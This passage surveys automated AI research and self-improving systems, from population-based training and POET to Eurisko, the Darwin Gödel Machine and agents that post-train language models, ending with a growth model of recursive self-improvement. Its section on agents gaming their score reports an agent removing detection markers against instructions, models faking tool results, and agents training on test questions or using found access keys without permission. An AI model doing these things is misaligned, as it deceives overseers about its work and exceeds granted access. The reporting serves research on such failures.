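The other fault was entropy collapse in the Solver. The researchers trained the Solver with CISPO, the loss that Khatri and colleagues had preferred for its high ceiling. With this loss, the Solver became so predictable that it solved a problem either in all eight attempts or in none. Neither outcome gives the Conjecturer any reward, so it stopped learning too, and the system did no better than CISPO without self-play. A simpler rule, which trains the Solver only on problems it gets right at most half the time, kept the entropy stable.

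| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the original statements only | Baseline |
| Conjecturer that never sees the unsolved statements, and no Guide | No better than the baseline |
| Conjecturer that is not trained | Better than the baseline, but the Solver soon masters its problems |
| Trained Conjecturer, no Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Trained Conjecturer and Guide | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |

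The full method passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own ceiling was 7% higher. The Guide accounts for only 1.6 points of the difference, not much more than the reported uncertainty of 1.1 points. Basing the new problems on the unsolved statements seems to matter more.

After about 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the statements than a version with 671 billion weights could prove with four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and was credited with every one it had ever proved. Parallel sampling, which keeps drawing new attempts without any training, is a fairer comparison. The self-play method also proved more statements than parallel sampling, which is hard to explain if training only reduces the number of attempts needed to find a proof.

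The new method raised the plateau without a larger model or more human-written problems, so for this model the earlier limit came from the design of the training method. But the fitted curve for the new method also levels off, with about a third of the statements unproved. The method also depended on human judgement, because the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after watching a long trial run and picking out flaws in the problems it produced. They told the Guide to mark such problems down. The Guide never learns, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would have to for the hardest statements, because the kind of problem that helps the Solver will change as the Solver improves.

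## Automating the choice of learning rules, settings and training tasks

In the self-play method for Lean proofs, a model wrote the practice problems, but people wrote the instructions for judging them. Researchers have also automated other choices that engineers usually make, including settings, learning rules and whole training environments. In each case people still designed part of the system, and that part often determined where progress stopped.

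### Settings that change during training

Engineers usually tune settings by training a program several times and comparing the results. This is slow, and the best setting early in a run may be a poor one later. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that tunes settings while training is under way. It trains 10 to 80 copies of a program at once. One version works like this:

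1. Give each copy random starting weights and random settings, such as its learning rate.
2. Train every copy for 1 million to 10 million steps of play.
3. Rank the copies by their average reward over the last ten games.
4. Replace each copy in the bottom 20% with a duplicate of one from the top 20%, including its weights and settings.
5. Multiply each of the duplicate's settings by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and return to step 2.

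If a top copy has a learning rate of 0.001, its duplicate continues with 0.0008 or 0.0012. When smaller updates start to work better, copies with lower rates survive, and ten cuts in a row would bring the rate down to about 0.0001. In the experiments, learning rates fell this way on some tasks without a preset schedule. KataGo's developers had to make a similar change by hand to end their plateau in 2020.

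| Tasks | Copies | Random search | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels of a 3D maze game, DeepMind Lab | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| 4 Atari games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| 6 small StarCraft II tasks | 30 | 36% | 39% |

The scores are percentages of human performance. The random search trained the same number of copies for the same number of steps, but copied nothing between them. In the maze game, copying only the weights or tuning only the settings helped less than doing both. Training with the final settings from the start also did worse, so much of the benefit came from changing the settings during training.

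Translation offers a more direct comparison with engineers, because the baseline was an English-to-German program that people had tuned heavily, with some help from automatic search. Population-based training raised its score on a standard test from 22.30 to 22.65 and arrived at a learning-rate schedule much like the hand-tuned one.

People still chose the network, the algorithm, the tasks and the score. They also decided which settings could change, allowing three in the maze game and only the learning rate in StarCraft II. The method is greedy, because it keeps whatever scores best now. In the made-up example of two recipes for language models, it would have dropped the recipe that could eventually reach a higher score if it had compared them after 2,000 GPU-hours.

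### Learning rules discovered by training

Population-based training could tune α in the value rule for noughts and crosses, but it could not replace the formula. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search for new formulas that made random changes to candidate rules and tested them on simple games. Good rules appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 changes, or about three days of computing, but to save time the researchers had included human-designed algorithms such as DQN in the starting population. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) instead describes a method that learned both what a program should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

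*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of a paper in *Nature*, presents a much larger version called DiscoRL. Its learning rule is a neural network, the *meta-network*, which starts with random weights. Each game-playing program, or agent, outputs move probabilities and some extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and sets targets for the agent's outputs. Ordinary training then moves those outputs towards the targets.

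The outer objective is the reward that agents earn after learning in this way. A calculation called the *meta-gradient* gives the changes to the meta-network that would increase this reward. In a simplified example, the rule has one adjustable number, m, and raises an agent's weight by 0.3 × m. If each unit of that weight adds 2 to the agent's later reward, each unit of m adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the reward, so training increases m. The real calculation covers every weight in the meta-network and has to track how each one affects the agent through successive updates. Many agents, each in its own environment, share one meta-network, so the rule has to work for all of them.

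| Discovered rule | Environments used to discover it | Tests in environments new to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen (games with computer-generated levels), DMLab-30 (3D tasks), Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same games plus ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban |

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

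The rule was developed on the same Atari games that the new agents played, so the results in other environments are better evidence that it learned something general. Oh and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks. Disco103 was stronger than Disco57, and the rule also improved as they added environments, made them more varied and complex, and gave the agents more experience.

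People still supplied the environments, the outer objective and the general form of the update. The rule also stays fixed once discovery ends, so an agent trained with it has a better design but cannot improve that design further.

### Discovering a rule from random games

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) also tried to replace the human-designed games. Random neural networks determined what each action did in the new games and how much reward it earned. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard algorithm learned to beat simple patterns of action, then selected sixteen of these and used DiscoRL's method to discover a learning rule from them. New agents then trained with that rule on six human-designed games.

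| Average score | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Training on the random games improved the rule, which beat its untrained version on all six human games, the sixteen training games and four others from the same family. But it never beat DQN, a much older human-designed algorithm, on the human games. The rule came from a single discovery run with 225 million steps of experience, whereas Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best rule, so longer training might close the gap. The random games also gave a reward at every step and always lasted 128 steps, so they offered little practice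 for a task like Acrobot, where an agent must build up momentum before it reaches the goal.

Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of the six games. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read a few numbers or the console's memory, while DiscoRL's agents had learned from images over much longer runs. The comparison suggests that how well a discovered rule works can depend on the conditions in which it was discovered, but it doesn't refute the published results.

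### Obstacle courses that grow harder

A task generator can also adapt to the programs it trains. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested this with simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. The system starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

1. Make random changes to courses that their walkers can already finish. Keep new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, favouring those least like earlier ones.
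2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Try the walkers on one another's courses, and replace a walker if another does better.

The last operation can help in ways that are hard to plan. In one run, a walker learned to shuffle across flat ground in a crouch. The system moved a copy to a course with stumps, where the copy had to stand up to get over them. The copy did better than the original once the system moved it back to the flat course. After further training it scored 349, while the crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training.

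The researchers then picked five of the difficult courses POET had solved and trained new walkers on them directly. None scored above 40; success required 230. Many stopped in front of the first large obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty and standing still almost none. Training walkers on a planned series of courses, each slightly harder than the last, often worked for the easier targets but failed for the harder ones with the same amount of computation. This comparison favored POET, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. In a cleaner test, the researchers removed the transfers between courses, and POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

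POET stopped producing useful new courses after about 20,000 rounds. People had described each course with a handful of numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and the system ran out of new combinations worth learning. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that generates the terrain and can grow more complex over time.

They also needed a new test of novelty, because the old one compared the hand-picked numbers. The new test measures how differently two courses rank the same walkers. A large difference suggests that the new course demands different skills. Suppose three walkers finish in the order A, B, C on one course. The test converts these ranks to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A second course with the same order has a distance of 0 from the first, even if it looks different. If the order is C, B, A, the distance is √(1² + 0² +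 1²), or about 1.41, the largest possible for three walkers.

With both changes, the system was still creating and solving new courses when the experiment ended at 60,000 rounds. Progress slowed slightly after 30,000 because walkers needed longer to learn the harder courses. Redesigning the task generator got the system past one plateau, but Wang and colleagues expect progress to stop eventually, once the system runs out of new terrain this walker can physically cross.

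### XLand and the adaptive agents

DeepMind built a much larger source of tasks in XLand, a 3D world where the terrain, objects, other players and goals can all change. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built goals from simple relations, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. For instance, hide and seek needs only two goals: one player has to see the other, and the other has to stay out of sight.

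Training on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce a broadly capable agent. The researchers instead changed the mix as the agents improved, and each generation of agents learned partly from the one before. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including types of game it had never practised. Earning some reward is a weak test of skill, but the result shows that the agent's abilities extended well beyond one game.

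In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules to XLand that agents often had to discover by experiment, such as two objects vanishing when they touch and a third appearing. This version allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. One way of choosing among them keeps an archive of tasks that seem to leave the agent the most room for improvement, and replaces the least useful one when a newly drawn task looks more useful. The resulting agent, AdA, could work out an unfamiliar task within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, using its memory without changing its weights.

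AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, according to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). AdA cannot have run out of tasks, since even at a billion tasks per second, a month would cover fewer than 10¹⁶ of its 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. But a task counts as new even if it only replaces a purple sphere with a yellow one, which teaches an experienced agent very little. Hughes and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network, since increasing either the network or the number of tasks helped agents handle a wider range of environments.

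They suggest that a *world model* could supply richer tasks. A world model is a network that learns, for example from video, to predict what will happen next, including the results of actions. An agent could practise inside these predictions, in scenes that nobody had programmed. Genie, a world model they mention, already shows that a network trained on video can serve as a simulator, but their paper does not test whether practising in a world model keeps an agent improving for longer. The range of tasks would depend on what the model had learned, and an agent might also learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

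### The argument for open-ended learning

Hughes and colleagues argue that a system needs an endless supply of tasks or discoveries that are both new and learnable if it is to become and remain superhuman across many fields. They define this property, *open-endedness*, from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. On average:

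- The system is *novel* if, for a given t, there is always a later item with a larger error than any chosen item T.
- It is *learnable* if seeing more items before T makes the error on T smaller.

For example, an observer who has seen 10 obstacle courses might have a prediction error of 3 on course 20 and 5 on course 50, which suggests novelty. If the error on course 50 falls to 2 after the observer has seen 40 courses, the courses are also learnable. A television showing random noise fails the novelty test because the observer soon learns all it can about the noise. A television that someone keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the learnability test because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

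The argument is that a fixed dataset eventually stops being novel, because a good enough observer will learn its patterns. Collecting enough data in advance would be inefficient, because what counts as new depends on what the system and its observers have already learned. The system therefore has to keep producing new experience, much as scientists choose their next experiment after seeing the last result.

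The first step fits the evidence from language models, which stop learning from a fixed set of questions once they have mastered the ones they can solve. But the conclusion does not apply to every narrow system. A Hex program needs enough variety to reach perfect play, and after that no new task could improve its results. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended because it kept finding moves that surprised experts and that people could learn from, but they point out that self-play at Go cannot by itself lead to scientific discoveries.

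The proposed remedy is also open to objection, because a fixed task generator can produce only what its encoding allows and a fixed test of novelty can detect only the differences it measures. The design of either could therefore limit the system. Hughes and colleagues accept this for the generators in POET and AdA. Their definition also needs a fixed part, because the observer must choose how to measure errors before seeing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's output, invent something interesting and credit the system with it.

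Some researchers hope that large language models can help by judging which tasks people would find interesting. They would recognise far more kinds of novelty than a formula based on the height of stumps. But they could still misjudge some tasks, and a system that trains against them for long enough may learn to exploit those errors, much as the Lean problem-writer learned to earn its fixed reward with long, useless statements.

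### When the remaining limit matters

These methods automate one part of the design, but people still set another part at a higher level. Population-based training adjusts the learning rate by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2, and people choose those factors. DiscoRL discovers the learning rule from games that people choose. Another system could make these choices too, but people would then have to design that system.

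The limit at the higher level matters most when the available choices run out during training, as they did for the original POET. It also matters when the choices are endless but few are useful for learning, which may explain why the rule discovered from random games did poorly on Acrobot. Researchers can test for this limit by enlarging the fixed part and seeing whether the plateau rises. The plateau rose when Wang and colleagues gave POET a richer way to describe courses, and AdA's results also improved with more tasks.

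Sometimes the choice at the higher level hardly matters. A learning rate that is ten times too high can ruin a run, but changing it by 30% at each step instead of 20% would probably make much less difference. Jaderberg and colleagues used the same two factors to adjust settings for mazes, Atari, StarCraft II and translation, although they needed larger ones for networks that generate images. If people can set the higher level once and reuse it for many tasks, they don't need to intervene at every plateau.

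Reuse works only if the higher level has learned from a wide enough variety of tasks. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks in which a machine must discover a better algorithm, and includes a system that improves the machine's instructions. After working with only one task, that system wrote instructions full of details about the Atari games Breakout and Freeway, including how wide the network should be. Such instructions may not help much with a robot or a board game.

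The higher level of a narrow system does not need an endless range. In Go, a generator that could start games from any legal position would include every ring and corner pattern that KataGo misjudges. That range would be wide enough to reach the limit of the game, but most random positions would teach the program nothing about its faults, so the difficulty would be choosing useful ones with a reasonable amount of computing power. Similarly, program code can express any learning rule that a computer can run, so a machine that edits code is unlikely to run out of designs. Its progress depends on how well it can find and test the good ones.

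## Programs that rewrite their own code

A program that edits its own code can reach almost any design, but most edits to a working program make it worse. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran into this problem with Eurisko, a program he conceived in 1976. Eurisko discovered rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, and used them to guide its search for more. It had no neural network, but it is a useful early test of self-improvement because Lenat recorded what the program could change, how much he helped and where it got stuck.

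### How Eurisko changed its own rules

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored everything it knew as separate records. A record might describe a weapon, a mathematical operation or a heuristic, and it included a worth between 0 and 1,000 that changed with experience. Eurisko repeatedly picked a task, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant and reviewed the results. Since heuristics were also records, it could apply one heuristic to another.

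One of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. When Eurisko applied this to a heuristic called H12, it replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it, wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and tracked how well each one worked. One rule it kept was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

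Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than 100 pages, and each ship had about 50 adjustable features. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand and supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then changed the fleet, simulated battles that took 2 to 30 minutes each, and turned the differences between winning and losing fleets into new design rules.

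Eurisko designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty ships with huge guns. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15, and after three more exchanges the count was 46 to 1. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules to remove its main advantages, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

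Eurisko had mainly found loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew, for instance, cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The search took 1,300 hours of computing, and Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won alone. The victories are good evidence that a program could find designs people had missed, but not that it could keep improving unattended. Lenat had also let Eurisko edit its own main control loop, but its changes there always caused bugs.

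### Why useful edits became rare

Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program by Lenat that started from set theory and went on to define numbers and primes. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by changing and combining these pieces. Many basic mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change often produced another useful idea. As AM built on its own concepts, their definitions grew to half a page, and fewer of the changes produced anything useful.

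Heuristics were difficult to rewrite from the start, because the code for a single one could fill more than a page. Suppose, for illustration, that a change to one line has an independent 10% chance of clashing with each of the other lines. Then 81% of edits would leave a 3-line heuristic working, compared with only 0.2% for a 60-line heuristic.

To fix this, Lenat split each heuristic into many small labelled parts. The average part shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to produce useful heuristics much more often. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) therefore treats the way a program represents its ideas as central. A program that builds on its own discoveries has to keep improving this representation, or it will no longer suit the program's new ideas and useful edits will become rare again. Eurisko did some of this itself, adding about one new type of part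 for every seven heuristics it found.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, identified another way that a program can get stuck. AM had moved from lists to numbers with a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T. All lists of three items became T, T, T, which is a workable stand-in for the number three. But the heuristic recognised only a few simple kinds of similarity between lists and could do nothing further with its own output. AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program stops at some level of sophistication unless its new concepts can serve as inputs to the process that created them.

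There is little evidence for these explanations. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

### From proof to testing

Language models have eased Lenat's problem, because they can write long programs whose parts work together. But a change that runs correctly may still not improve the program, so a self-improving program also needs a way to test whether its changes help.

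The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after finding a mathematical proof that the change increases its expected success. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as the first concept of a problem solver that could rewrite itself completely.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For instance, giving a new testing tool to a program that writes code could confuse the language model that has to use it, even if the tool seems certain to help. Whether the tool confuses the model depends on the model's training and on the task.

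Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces proof with testing. It improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it, including the model's instructions and tools. The DGM works like this:

1. Start an archive with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
3. Have the parent study the records of its own test attempts, choose one improvement and write it into a copy of its code.
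4. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it can still edit code.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent, then return to step 2.

The archive keeps weaker agents because they may lead to better ones. Two changes in the best agent's lineage temporarily lowered the score.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a language model choose the best attempt.

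A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same language model, so about two weeks of automated redesign roughly matched the human work. The model's training data probably included material about coding agents, so some of its improvements may not have been new ideas.

### How much self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with one part removed.

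| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change could hold back later changes, and the system gained almost nothing. When the starting agent made every change, the best score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, and letting improved agents make the changes added another 11. On these figures, more than half of the gain came from repeated trial and selection, and the rest from agents becoming better at changing code.

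There is some direct evidence that the agents became better at rewriting their own code. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. This is a modest example of recursive self-improvement, in which one improvement makes the next easier to find.

The comparison has weaknesses. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, more than twice the roughly $10,000 for each version without self-modification or the archive. On Polyglot, a difference of ten points is only five tasks. The best agent's Polyglot score also fell from 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search to 30.7% on the full set, which suggests the search favoured agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

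The DGM changed the code around its language model but never the model's weights, and the researchers kept the archive and the method of choosing parents fixed. Zhang and colleagues expect the model's ability to limit the system, and they leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. A better model could raise that limit. When they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agents from the SWE-bench run, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. But the best agent from the Polyglot run helped the same model much less, raising its score from 35.6% to 36.8%.

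Later systems can change more of their own design or choose parents differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its *clade*, the agents descended from it. Suppose agent A scores 50% but its offspring average 40%, while agent B scores 45% and its offspring average 52%. If both have the same number of offspring, the DGM would favour A and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, another 2026 system, which makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and reports gains in more than one field.

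### AlphaEvolve and the models it runs on

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a similar search to improve programs for other tasks rather than its own code. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve then picks programs from a database and has language models modify them. It runs and scores the results, and adds the best correct programs to the database. It can also evolve several populations of programs separately to preserve variety.

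The method suits any problem whose solutions a program can score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how researchers used it to find new mathematical constructions, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among its other uses.

Novikov and colleagues, who introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025, used it to speed up the training of the Gemini models that it runs on. AlphaEvolve improved code for multiplying matrices, making it 23% faster on average and cutting Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the old code took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast replacement could have saved no more than that. The saving is valuable because training is so expensive, but faster training doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at improving code.

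People can also spend a long time working out what counts as a better program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve, which automates the search for programs, spent many months refining their goals because early results revealed constraints they had not thought to specify.

### Agents that train language models

Changing a model's weights is closer to what machine-learning engineers do. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do *post-training*, the stage that turns a model trained only to predict text into a useful assistant. An agent receives a small model, a test and ten hours on one powerful GPU. It has to find or create training data, choose a method and train the model to do well on the test.

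In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions released by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. Agents sometimes did better than the developers on a single target, such as choosing and calling software functions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results from November for one of the small models, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights.

| Test | Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent using Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's version |
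|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (BFCL) | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
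| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

The untrained model averaged 4.5%, so the agent using GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 79% of the gain that the developer's version did. The March and November averages cover different sets of small models, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress exactly, but the newer agents clearly came much closer to the developers' results on this model.

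The agents have an advantage in this comparison because they train for one test at a time, while the developer's version has to do well on a wide range of tasks. But they also have only ten hours on one GPU, which is very little compute for post-training. That may be why both agents did poorly at competition mathematics, even though a program can easily check the answers.

People are also still redesigning the agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving agents more structure. One arranges the agents' attempts at preparing data in a tree and records what worked, and another divides the job into explicit stages, such as planning and evaluation. RSI-Dojo instead generates post-training tasks for agents to practise on, so that the language model itself can learn to do post-training.

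### Research problems with and without a clear score

Agents have done well on research problems that come with a good measure of success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Each method was scored by how much it recovered of the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one would score 80%, a method that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97 of the gap. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that nine agents reached 0.97 on a chat dataset after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents outperformed human researchers on the same problem.

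*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on ten kinds of unwanted model behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, then used public tests to check whether the behaviour had improved and the model had kept its general abilities. They found fixes for all ten. According to Anthropic, the best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

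The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human ideas closed 20%. A model that started at 60% would therefore reach 94% with the agents' methods and 68% with the human ideas. But the agents could test and revise their methods, and the comparison is between their best results and the average human idea. The result is strong evidence that agents can search well when they have a good test, but weaker evidence that their ideas are better than the researchers' before testing.

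These results suggest that automated redesign works best where a reliable score is quick to obtain. Eurisko could simulate a battle in minutes, and AlphaEvolve can time a piece of code. An agent with such a score can make up for poor guesses by testing many of them. Without one, it has to judge which ideas are promising. If experts disagree about that, a machine trained to match their choices would be learning from an unreliable score. The experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the score, but PostTrainBench partly supports this conclusion. Compared with the developer's version, the agent using GPT-5.6 Sol did best on function calls, which a program can check, and worst on open-ended requests, which need a judge.

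Wins give chess and Go programs a trustworthy score, but measuring it can require long tests, as it does for Stockfish. For the DGM, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks using a cheaper model. About 41 of the 80 agents in the main run could still edit code, so testing them on 60 tasks each would have cost over $14,000, most of the total bill. Quick tests that predict the results of long ones would make either kind of redesign much cheaper.

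Some research may have no adequate test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment of whether a new AI system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

### Agents that game their own score

A self-modifying program can also raise its score without getting better at its task. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to build because heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including the safeguards. Lenat finally moved a small part of the program into code that the rest could not modify.

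The DGM shows that protecting the scoring code may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the language model had a long history to read, it sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and fake test results instead of running the tool. They set the DGM to fix this. To detect the fakes, they placed special markers in the record of every real tool use, so that if the model copied the markers into its own text, they would know it was imitating a tool.

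One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers the detector relied on, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model still invented tool results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine fix, so choosing by score alone would have favoured the agent that cheated. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible.

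The main SWE-bench experiment carried a similar risk. The instructions for choosing the next improvement included the tests for a task, so an agent could have built the answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and changes and found no sign of this, and the gains on other tasks make it less likely.

On PostTrainBench, some agents trained the small model on the test questions. Others downloaded an already post-trained model, or found access keys for commercial models and used them without permission to generate training data. Each shortcut can raise the score, but copying a finished model or memorising a test does not improve the training method. Someone has to check how the agent got its result to catch these shortcuts, which adds work to the automatic scoring.

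## A growth model of repeated self-improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents became better at editing their own code, but 80 rounds are too few to show how progress would change over a longer run. Progress could keep accelerating if a machine runs the outer loop and every gain makes it a better engineer. It could also fade, because the easiest improvements tend to come first.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the speed at which a system improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A system that redesigns itself adds to the optimisation power as it gets better, but recalcitrance may also rise as the good ideas run out.

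Economists use a more exact version, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, measured for example by how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. R is the research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth rate is a proportion of A, so a rate of 0.05 a month means A rises by about 5% a month.

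The exponent λ describes how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

### When growth speeds up

Now suppose that the software does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research, so R = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the equation gives

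growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Researchers usually write this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Growth speeds up when r is above 1.

With β set to 1, λ equals r. At r = 0.7, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, so the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long. At r = 1.3, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.23, so the next takes 0.81 times as long. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

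| Doubling of A | Months at r = 0.7 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 5.2 |
| Tenth | 78.0 | 12 | 1.8 |
| All ten together | 363 | 120 | 56 |

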